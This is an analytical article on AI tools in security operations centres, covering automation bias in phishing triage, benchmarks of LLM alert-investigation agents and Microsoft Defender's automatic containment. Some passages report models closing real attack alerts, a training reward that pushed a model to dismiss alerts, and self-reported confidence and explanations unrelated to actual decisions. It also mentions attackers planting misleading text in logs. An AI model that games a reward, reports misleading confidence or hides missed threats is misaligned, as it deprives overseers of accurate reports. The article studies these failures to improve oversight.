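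This is an example of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing the research on people, distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. In Microsoft's trial, a false alarm could lead to an error of commission, and a false all-clear to an error of omission.

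Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, about 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but at that speed a whole queue would have taken under a minute.) They were also not significantly more likely to accept a false alarm. This second finding is weak because each analyst saw only one false alarm, and the data are consistent both with no effect and with automation bias raising the error rate by 25 percentage points.

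Part of the aware group's deference was reasonable. Only one in 20 of the emails the agent cleared was malicious. Unaided analysts suspected 83% of the planted false negatives and 35% of the correctly cleared emails, so an analyst's suspicion multiplies the odds that an email is malicious by about 2.4, raising the probability from 5% to about 11%. Under the trial's scoring, flagging an email raised the expected score only if the probability was above 20%. An analyst with average judgement who wanted the most points would therefore have agreed with the agent. A real organisation might lose the equivalent of far more than four points to a missed phishing email, so it should want its analysts to flag emails at a much lower probability.

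The order of the queue may also explain some of the gap. The aware group saw the false negative somewhere among the last 20 emails, after a run of malicious ones, while the control group saw it at a random position. Bono does not report the miss rate of the blind group, which saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts. Comparing the two groups' miss rates would have isolated the effect of seeing the verdicts.

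### Closing reports that nobody has read

Bono uses the 46% figure to argue that people should not review the emails the agent clears, which is how Microsoft's product already works. If analysts mostly agree when the agent judges an email harmless, their review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

The effect on safety depends on the agent's recall. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the combined recall is 0.8 × 0.88, or about 70%. Control analysts who read everything reached 79%. To match them, the agent would need a recall of about 90%.

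Applying the trial's rates to 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them malicious, shows what an organisation would gain and lose if the agent had 80% precision and 80% recall.

| Procedure | Malicious emails caught (of 118) | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts read everything, without AI | 93 | about 310 | about 39 hours |
| Analysts read only what the agent flags | 83 | about 13 | about 7 hours |
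| Analysts read everything and see the agent's verdicts | 96 | about 130 | about 32 hours |

Reviewing the cleared emails can therefore still catch malicious ones. Even with the verdict in front of them, 54% of aware analysts caught the planted false negative. Reading every email instead of only the flagged ones would catch about 13 more malicious emails for about 25 hours of work, or roughly two hours each. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage a stolen password could do to the organisation.

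The strongest argument for Microsoft's procedure is that many teams do not have 39 hours to spend. In seven hours, unaided analysts would review about 180 emails and catch about 17 malicious ones, compared with 83 with the agent. The procedure makes an overstretched team safer, but it would probably make a team that already reads every report slightly less safe. Much of that added risk would fall on employees, because someone who reports a suspicious message and sees the report closed may assume the message is safe and follow the link.

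Bono nevertheless writes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs", because the difference in recall was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). That does not show that recall was unaffected, since a small trial can miss a substantial effect. A calculation from the published figures suggests that recall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 15 points worse to 8 points better. One of Bono's research questions was whether recall stays within a narrow band of the manual result, such as 3 points, and the estimated loss of 4 points is outside that band.

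The raw gap is larger, at 9 points. Bono reduces it to 4 by adjusting for experience, because the least experienced analysts had better recall and made up only 20% of the aware group, compared with 31% of the control group. Bono estimates their advantage at 8 to 9 points, so their smaller share of the aware group would account for only about one point of the gap. The rest of the adjustment must come from other differences in experience that the paper does not describe.

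The agent's perfect score on the original sample is also weak evidence that it reliably catches malicious emails, because the sample had only 11 of them. An agent that catches 80% of malicious emails would get all 11 right about 9% of the time. All ten planted false negatives came from the same 11 emails, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could have affected the results. Bono made the planted errors from emails the agent had classified correctly, whereas an agent's real mistakes are more likely to involve emails that also deceive people. Human review might therefore catch fewer real mistakes than the trial suggests, which would support Bono's proposal.

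Bono works for the company that sells the agent, and the paper endorses how the product already works. Still, the trial randomly assigned participants and planted errors, and the paper reports the unfavourable 46% result. Most other studies in this field did not test what happens when the AI is wrong.

### Other trials and who paid for them

Microsoft also ran the earlier trials of Security Copilot, its LLM assistant for security staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) asked participants to investigate simulated attacks and gave half of them the assistant. Among the 147 security professionals, those with the assistant were 7% more accurate and, at equal accuracy, 23% faster. Among the 149 novices, those with it were 35% more accurate and 26% faster. Professionals with the assistant were 26% slower at choosing the right response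 to an incident, though, possibly because it took more than 20 seconds to open.

Professionals with the assistant also wrote incident summaries that contained 49% more of the key facts, but an LLM graded the summaries, and its instructions did not ask it to look for unsupported claims. Participants could paste in the assistant's text unchanged, and an invented detail would not have lowered their scores. Novices estimated that the assistant had saved them 38 minutes, but control participants took only five minutes longer, so the novices' enthusiasm is poor evidence of how much the tool helped.

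Microsoft published two more studies in 2024. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* reports a 35% improvement in accuracy and a 30% reduction in time. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu studied live security teams instead of simulated tasks and found that incidents took 30% less time to resolve after a team adopted the assistant. They do not treat this as proof that the assistant caused the improvement, because organisations chose whether to adopt it.

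The largest comparable test from outside Microsoft also has a commercial sponsor. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 people investigated two simulated alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins. The Alliance randomly assigned them to work manually or with an AI agent from the sponsor, Dropzone AI. Those with the agent finished 45% to 61% faster. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), Dropzone is a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the research. Dropzone AI (2025) describes the study as independent.

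The published accuracy figures conflict. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), analysts with AI were right 97% of the time on the first alert and 85% on the second, while analysts without it were right 68% and 63% of the time. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the figures without AI as 86% and 81%. If those are correct, the advantage with AI was 11 percentage points on the first alert and 4 on the second, instead of 29 and 22.

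Both groups were about equally confident in their answers, which is weak evidence that analysts did not rely too heavily on the AI, although Virtualization Review presents it as a sign of this. By the Alliance's figures, manual analysts were just as confident but were wrong about a third of the time, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. A better test would be to give some participants a wrong AI verdict, as Bono did.

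### Independent evidence

Researchers without a product to sell have mostly run smaller experiments, field studies and interviews. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, had 34 people who were not security analysts judge emails with and without an LLM. Working with the LLM raised their precision from 73% to 77% and their recall from 91% to 94%. They were more likely to follow the LLM when its answers sounded certain, whether or not they were right. In the phishing task, participants changed 14 wrong answers to right ones after consulting the LLM, and three right answers to wrong ones. The net effect was positive, as in Microsoft's trial, but the model was small and dated.

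*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a field study, is more informative about daily work. With funding from the US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research, the researchers spent 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an AI agent that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts a report, and six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts. The analysts reused at least part of its draft in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They deleted its recommended action in a third of cases. One analyst noticed that the agent had invented a suspicious web address and asked where the address had come from.

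The researchers take this as some reassurance that analysts do not trust AI blindly. Yet the agent labelled 38 alerts harmless, and the published counts imply that the analysts accepted every one of those verdicts. In all seven outright disagreements, the agent suspected an attack and the analyst did not. The agent may have been right about all 38, but nobody independently investigated the alerts to check, and Microsoft's trial found that people were least likely to question a verdict that an alert was harmless. The study also had no control group, and its estimate that the agent saved 30% to 50% of analysts' time relies on their memory of how long the work used to take.

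By the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", referring to the agent. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and heard worries about such dependence. The interviewees valued LLMs for routine writing, but most rejected them for core decisions such as analysing incidents. As they delegated more, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks they might miss through over-reliance.

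### Reducing automation bias

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's verdict, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews the research, reports that such methods reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. However, three versions failed to reduce the bias in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent.

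Medicine is a closer comparison with triage. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some clinicians received the AI's opinion first and others used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources, but neither clearly did better than the AI alone.

In phishing triage, analysts who decided before seeing the agent's verdicts would lose much of the time it saves and make the same errors as unaided analysts. Suppose they reviewed the emails that the agent cleared in the example of 1,000 reports. At the control group's rates, they would catch about 20 of the 24 malicious emails that the agent missed, compared with 13 if they saw the verdicts, but they would also wrongly flag about 300 harmless ones.

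Microsoft's trial gave the aware group a justification for each verdict, which let them check the AI's reasoning, but this did not prevent the misses. A convincing explanation can even make people less likely to resist wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 71% to 83% with an LLM's help. But when its advice came with a supporting citation, the share of wrong advice they resisted fell from 92% to 35%.

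Five studies with 731 participants found that explanations work better when checking them is easier than doing the task from scratch, according to *AI Watchdog*. This fits what happened at the university, where analysts at first distrusted the agent's written summaries of its searches and one repeated every search by hand. Banstola and colleagues then added automatic screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted, which the text-only model could not have invented as it could a sentence about a search result. Analysts used the agent much more after that. Only three alerts predate the change, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

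The form of the explanation may also matter. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four forms on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants were right 65% of the time with a confidence score alone, 71% with a written rationale, 78% when the software showed which change in the evidence would alter its verdict, and 82% with a confidence score plus an optional rationale. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically. The study was small and had no group working without AI, and Rajhans is a manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

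Employers can also reduce time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but the results suggest that it made the errors more severe. Microsoft's trial rewarded speed, as many SOCs do, so some participants may have agreed with the agent because checking would have lowered their pay.

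A team could also keep the automatic closures and have analysts review a small random sample of the closed reports without seeing the agent's verdicts. At the control group's pace, a weekly sample of 50 emails would take about two hours to review. If the agent missed phishing as often as in the example, three months of samples would contain about 17 missed emails, enough for a rough estimate of its recall on the organisation's own mail. Because unaided analysts wrongly flag so many harmless emails, someone more experienced would have to check each email they flag.

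## AI agents that investigate alerts on their own

A reported phishing email contains most of the evidence, but an alert about a login or a web server may contain little more than a time, a machine, an account and the name of a rule, so someone has to search the logs to find out what happened. AI agents now do these searches. Some also close the alerts they judge harmless, and people may never look at those alerts again.

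### One investigation, step by step

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a simple agent whose steps are easy to follow. It starts with an alert about a web server, worded only "Suspicious behaviour", and a summary of the network alerts from the surrounding half hour.

1. An LLM forms a hypothesis about what might be happening, such as password guessing, and plans searches that would show it. It can choose up to four searches from a fixed menu, write one database query of its own and search the text logs for keywords.
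2. Ordinary software checks the queries, runs them and stores the results. It returns at most five rows per query, which keeps the material short but can cut off something important.
3. A second call to the LLM summarises the results and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. A third call reads only the summary and gives a verdict: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. The last of these sends the agent back to step 1, but only once.

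In the published example, the logs showed 286 failed logins for a user called daryl, all from one address. The agent concluded with 0.9 confidence that someone was guessing passwords and advised the team to reset daryl's password. The address was 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so an analyst would still have to find the attacker's real address in another log.

The researchers ran each of four small models 100 times on the logs of this attack and 100 times on harmless logs. Without the searches, no model called the attack malicious. With them, the models did so in 81% to 100% of runs, and they called harmless logs malicious in only 2 of 400 runs. GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but answered "uncertain" on every harmless run, so an analyst would have had to check all of those. Every run used the same two half-hours of logs, so the figures are better evidence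 of how consistent the models are than of how they would handle other attacks.

### ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers replayed four days of logs from a public dataset through a SIEM, which raised alerts as it would on a live network. The dataset labels which events belonged to an attack. The resulting benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, has 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless.

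The agent receives one alert and no other evidence. It can look up related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over time and look for unusual spikes. It must then escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it, and justify the decision. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an LLM's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1. The counts below are derived from their published figures.

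| Method | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, after which the model criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
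| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, after which the model writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 | 69 |

The simplest method did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification dismissed 70% and used more than six times as much text per alert. The tests used GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025, so current models might miss fewer attacks with any of these methods.

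### Empty searches

An agent's search can return nothing because nothing happened, or because the agent used the wrong time window or search term. In both cases, the agents often treated the empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. On harmless alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

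Most alerts are harmless, so dismissing one after a search finds no records is usually correct. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. A team that measured only overall accuracy might never notice the missed attacks.

This correlation does not prove that empty searches caused the misses, since attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise, and 391 of the 602 misses came after at least one search had found something. But comparing two of the methods suggests that finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty. On the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall because its searches more often found no records. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five methods, so the evidence was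 usually available.

A mistaken escalation takes some of an analyst's time, but the analyst can correct it. A mistaken dismissal may go unnoticed, so dismissing an alert ought to require more evidence. Yet four of the five methods found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

### Why reviewing its own work made the model worse

With Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, the model reviews its verdict in the same context, so it rereads its earlier reasoning along with the evidence. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132.

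Asking a model to doubt its verdict seems to change the verdict without reliably improving it. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved nothing new and was only reinterpreting records it had already read. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

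### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among three LLM roles and one ordinary program.

1. The system writes the alert into a ledger, a record to which later steps can add entries but in which they can't change any.
2. An LLM called the Strategist requests up to five searches. Its instructions treat dismissal as the riskier decision and tell it to try other search terms or time windows when it finds nothing. They also say that signs of an attacker's tool in the alert itself are enough to escalate.
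3. The Executor, a program without an LLM, runs each search, retries it if necessary and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
4. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
5. A second LLM role, the Adversary, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or if specific information is missing.
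6. A third role, the Judge, makes the decision or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search.

In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist concluded with 0.95 confidence that this was an attack, reasoning that a person would not log in so fast. The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed login and no connection from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. Without the review, an analyst would have opened an investigation into the employee's account.

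AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 US cents.

### Where the improvement came from

The Judge overturned the Strategist on 31 alerts, all harmless ones that the Strategist would have escalated, which reduced false alarms from 43 to 12. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of a real attack, and with GPT-4.1 it never requested a second round. The entire fall in missed attacks therefore happened in the first four steps, before any review.

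A smaller experiment on 300 alerts also supports this. The Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system, while using less than a fifth as much text. Tsegai and colleagues did not test the Strategist's instructions separately from the Executor, so it's unclear which helped more. Together they limited empty searches to 10 of AIDA's 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the other methods. Four of those 10 were among the seven attacks AIDA missed.

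The benchmark was also easier than it sounds. Two rules about web requests that ended in errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule fired on any harmless activity in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. Most of the attack alerts came from an attacker scanning the website for weaknesses, and the Strategist's instructions suit such alerts well. The researchers had adjusted those instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. AIDA missed all three alerts about a different kind of scan and one of the two about the attacker gaining administrator rights, though five alerts are too few to support a conclusion.

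Results on a second set of logs are more reassuring. It contained 337 alerts, only 20 of them from an attack, which included password cracking and data theft. With the same instructions, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing but the original alert. All three LLM roles accepted that incomplete evidence. A reviewer who sees only the ledger can easily overlook evidence that AIDA never searched for.

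The results also depend on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attack alerts. A team that follows Hugging Face's advice to keep a model on its own machines would need to test that model first.

### A study in which the LLM hid attacks

A month later, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, reported much worse results for LLM triage. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 employees and 26 types of attack. The simulation also included plenty of harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage or employees opening new applications because of a reorganisation.

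Conventional detectors score the events, and other software combines weak signals about the same person or device into alerts, which reduces 422,509 events a day to about 85 alerts. The LLM then receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some facts about the person, such as their role and usual hours. It can close the alert or leave it for an analyst.

Canale scored a day and a half of alerts, 59 of which showed the model at least one event from an attack. The detectors had found 39 of the 73 separate attacks.

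| Setup | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert | Recall (of 73 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 32.7 | none | none | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 | 0.41 |

The first two LLM setups removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. An analyst working from the remaining alerts would have had no sign that these attacks were missing.

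### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' results are more similar than their headlines suggest. Without search tools, Canale's LLM answers once from the evidence it receives, much as Direct-Prompt does after a few searches. Direct-Prompt dismissed 40% of attack alerts, and Canale's two models closed 36% and 53%. AIDA is the exception, and Canale did not test it.

Part of the remaining difference comes from the data. Most of ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts were about scans, which often leave obvious traces in the alert. Canale's simulated intruders use stolen sessions and legitimate tools, so their activity can look like ordinary work unless the model has information about the person and the circumstances. The earlier stages had also removed most of the easy harmless alerts before they reached the LLM, whereas ALERT-BENCH includes 433 successful mail logins and 25 antivirus updates.

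The agents also had different access to evidence. AIDA could search further, while Canale's LLM normally saw only 25 events. For six of the 65 genuine alerts, none of the events it saw came from the attack. When flash-lite could search for itself, recall rose from 0.30 to 0.47, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Gemini 4 gained much less. Access to more evidence helps, but a model with search tools can still close an alert about a real attack.

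Tsegai and colleagues counted alerts, while Canale's recall is based on the number of attacks. A single scan can produce a hundred alerts, and an analyst needs to see only one of them. Direct-Prompt dismissed 40 of the 126 alerts from one scan, but the other 86 would have been more than enough warning. Counting alerts therefore makes the weaker methods look worse than they would be in practice. It also gives little weight to an intruder gaining administrator rights, which produced only two alerts but matters far more than another failed web request.

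Finally, attacks were far more common in these tests than in most SOCs, making up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH and 57% of those that Canale scored. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts. If only one alert in 1,000 were real, the same error rate would reduce its precision from 95% to about 8%. The chance of missing each attack would stay the same. In a queue of 10,000 alerts with ten attacks, a model with Gemini 4's rates would remove about 9,000 harmless alerts and close three or four of the real ones. The team would see the shorter queue immediately but might not learn of the missed attacks for months.

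### When an agent should close an alert

The right threshold for closing an alert depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being a real attack. Closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack, and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the resulting rule, which is to escalate when

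*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Canale's attempt to train a small model shows how easily a developer can set this threshold by accident. The model gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 point for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2*p* on average and referring it scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. After training, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen before, up from 36%. Canale suspects that the scoring was responsible but could not confirm it, because a penalty five times larger helped in one run and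 not in another.

Applying the rule also requires a reliable probability. Canale's trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because all their training examples used that number. A threshold on their stated confidence would have had no effect.

Canale's final design therefore limits which alerts the LLM can close. Alerts with a high risk score from the earlier software go straight to an analyst, and the LLM can close the others only if it reports at least 0.9 confidence. In three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the LLM's answers. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its answers. The detectors are a larger weakness, because they found 88% of the attacks of types their rules covered but only 17% of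 the others.

### What an analyst can check

An analyst should be able to check an agent's verdict without repeating the whole investigation, and citations to log lines are a good start. The system described in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) labels each log extract with its source file so that the LLM can attribute its findings. The prompt also includes an instruction to flag insufficient evidence.

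Checking citations reveals invented evidence, but it does not establish that the conclusion follows from the evidence. In Canale's experiment, neither Gemini model cited an event that was missing from its evidence, yet both closed many attack alerts. After training, 99% of the small model's citations pointed to events from the attack itself, but it still closed between 16% and 27% of the attack alerts. Attackers can also plant misleading text in the activity that systems log, so a genuine log line may contain a false statement.

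Cadet and colleagues identify three sources of failure: the system has no query for the relevant activity, the search leaves out relevant material, or the LLM reasons badly from what it has. Citations mostly help an analyst find bad reasoning. To find the other two, the analyst needs a record of every search, including its terms, time window and result. AIDA's ledger separates searches that found nothing from searches that failed, which is useful because a failed search provides no evidence.

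The record should also include what information was missing. In the clerk's case, it might include a note that the agent could not read the file server's logs. When AIDA's Adversary objects that information is missing, it has to name that information, and Eilertsen and colleagues' agent can answer "uncertain". The five methods in ALERT-BENCH could only escalate or dismiss an alert, so they could not report that information was missing.

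Shorter explanations are easier to read but can lose this information. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, train models to give three to five short points and treat these as the audit trail. They choose the points that most affect the model's prediction, so the explanation could easily omit a search that found nothing. An LLM wrote the training explanations for alerts whose correct label was already known. A model trained on them may get better at justifying a verdict without getting better at reporting how it reached one.

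### Whether written reasoning shows why a model decided

The model also generates its written explanation, which may not describe what determined the verdict. None of these studies tested this directly, but the constant 0.9 confidence clearly shows that a model's report about itself can be unrelated to the alert. Such explanations can still persuade people, as in Microsoft's phishing trial, where analysts often accepted a justification that came from a different email.

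Changing the evidence and running the model again is a better test. When Canale removed the facts about people's roles and working hours, flash-lite's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21, which shows that the model had been using them. An analyst could do the same with a single alert by removing one log line to see whether the verdict changes. The result may not be exactly repeatable. Flash-lite gave the same verdicts on all 169 alerts in both of Canale's runs, but Gemini 4 sometimes changed its answer. A team has to save the original evidence and output because it may not be able to recreate them after an incident.

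The written reasoning is still useful as a list of claims to check. AIDA's Adversary compares each factual claim in the Strategist's verdict with the ledger, without reading the reasoning behind the verdict. Hugging Face's investigators similarly matched the attackers' recovered logs to the company's own server records.

### What practitioners think

The SOC practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 had similar doubts. Many wanted to see an LLM's reasoning and sources so they could verify its assessment. Others thought this might not help. One analyst said the citations were not always reliable, and an engineer warned that an LLM can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

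The researchers asked participants to rate five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data and over-reliance. Participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview. They blamed time pressure, fatigue and habit, and some said analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI system. One SOC manager expected people to skip the review once because the tool had worked well, and then to keep skipping it until the LLM was making the decisions. Most participants preferred LLMs that assist people to ones that act alone, and a majority wanted LLMs to err towards false alarms.

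Many also complained that LLMs did not know their organisation. The same manager's LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. To solve this, *REFINE* (2026), a paper from Baidu and East China Normal University, proposes updating the agent's instructions based on analysts' decisions, and argues that fixed instructions go out of date as business priorities and normal activity change. However, this feedback can only correct errors that analysts notice, and they rarely notice an attack whose alert the agent has wrongly closed.

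The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told the interviewers that an LLM already triages its "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account signs in from two distant places within too short a time to travel between them. One analyst thought locking an account by mistake was not a serious problem because an administrator could unlock it the next day, but the employee would be unable to work until then.

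The participants were volunteers with LLM experience, mostly from Western Europe, and many described what they expected rather than what they had seen. They also talked mainly about general-purpose chatbots, not agents like AIDA. Their ratings are therefore better evidence of what worries analysts than of how often agents fail.

One security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when an LLM makes a mistake. A ledger like AIDA's would at least show what the agent had searched for and what the analyst could have known. Tsegai and colleagues have not tested how analysts use the ledger, and an agent that finishes an investigation every 13 seconds can produce records much faster than anyone can read them.

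## Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender

The agents in those tests could only escalate or dismiss an alert, so a person still decided how to respond to an attack. Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products, can respond without waiting for approval. Its automatic attack disruption feature disables accounts and cuts computers off from the network while an attack is under way.

### How attack disruption works

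Microsoft's documentation describes three stages.

1. Defender combines signals from computers, accounts, email, collaboration tools and cloud applications into a single incident.
2. It identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls and is using to spread.
3. It disables or contains them.

Attack disruption in Microsoft Defender is designed to combine signals rather than act on one suspicious file or address. A SOAR playbook can also combine signals, but the customer usually has to write it, whereas Microsoft builds and maintains attack disruption. Microsoft uses graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, which it trains on telemetry and past incidents. It tests new detectors in audit mode before they can affect customers, then releases them gradually.

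Microsoft says it keeps the precision of containment at 99% or higher, measured on real activity, so at most one action in a hundred should hit something harmless. Suppose the clerk's company, with its 1,000,000 events a day and 10 malicious ones, used a single detector that caught 99% of attacks. To reach 99% precision, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in ten million. Acting only on the clearest cases makes such precision achievable, but people have to handle the unclear ones. The documentation doesn't include a figure for recall, so readers can't tell from it what share of attacks the feature stops.

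Microsoft itself also judges which actions were correct, partly with machine learning, so the check could repeat the detector's mistakes. Cyber Security News reports Microsoft's figure of about 35,000 disrupted incidents a month. At 99% precision, up to 350 of those would be mistakes, and each could affect several people.

| Action | What Defender does | What an innocent user would notice |
|---|---|---|
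| Disable user | Suspends the account in the organisation's directory | Cannot sign in to services that rely on the account |
| Contain user | Blocks the account's access to protected devices but leaves it active in the directory | Cannot reach some computers and files |
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device | Loses connections to colleagues' machines and servers |
| Contain IP address (preview) | Blocks the network address of a device that Defender does not manage | Loses connections from that device to protected ones |
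| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts a computer off from the network, except for security services | Cannot work online until the isolation ends |

An analyst can undo any of these actions. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the incident page labels each disabled account and contained device, and the analyst selects one to re-enable or release it. Isolation also ends by itself after a time limit. A locked-out employee has to reach someone on the security team to have the action reversed. Other software can re-enable an account by accident. Microsoft warns in its setup instructions that a script that keeps every current employee's account enabled could let an attacker back in.

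Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that administrators can exclude particular users, device groups and network addresses, although the company advises against it. An organisation that wants to turn off automatic disruption entirely must open a support case and give a reason, and it will still receive the alerts.

An administrator could easily misread the device group settings and expect a person to approve each step when nobody will. One level, labeled "require approval for all folders", is described as requiring approval for every remediation action. Yet according to the setup instructions, attack disruption acts without asking on devices at the "semi" levels, including this one. To stop it, an administrator must choose "no automated response", which also turns off Defender's automated investigations for the group.

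### Microsoft's figures and outside tests

Microsoft illustrates device isolation with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to correlate them and choose an action, 14 more to start isolating the computer and 12 to finish. The computer was offline 128 seconds after the first alert, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity.

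Those 128 seconds do not include the time before detection. According to Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, but another part of the same account gives the time as about 09:23. If the timeline is right, the attacker had up to 53 minutes on the machine before Defender detected the attack. Microsoft suggests that the attacker could have stolen credentials if containment had been left to a person. This is reasonable, but nobody can know what the attacker would have done. Microsoft chose to publish the QNET case, which was a success, so it is weak evidence of how the feature usually performs.

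Outside tests provide little evidence of how often attack disruption would lock the wrong account. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2025) gave Microsoft Defender Antivirus 99% for protection and 100% for leaving legitimate software alone, but the antivirus is a different component, which checks files and programs.

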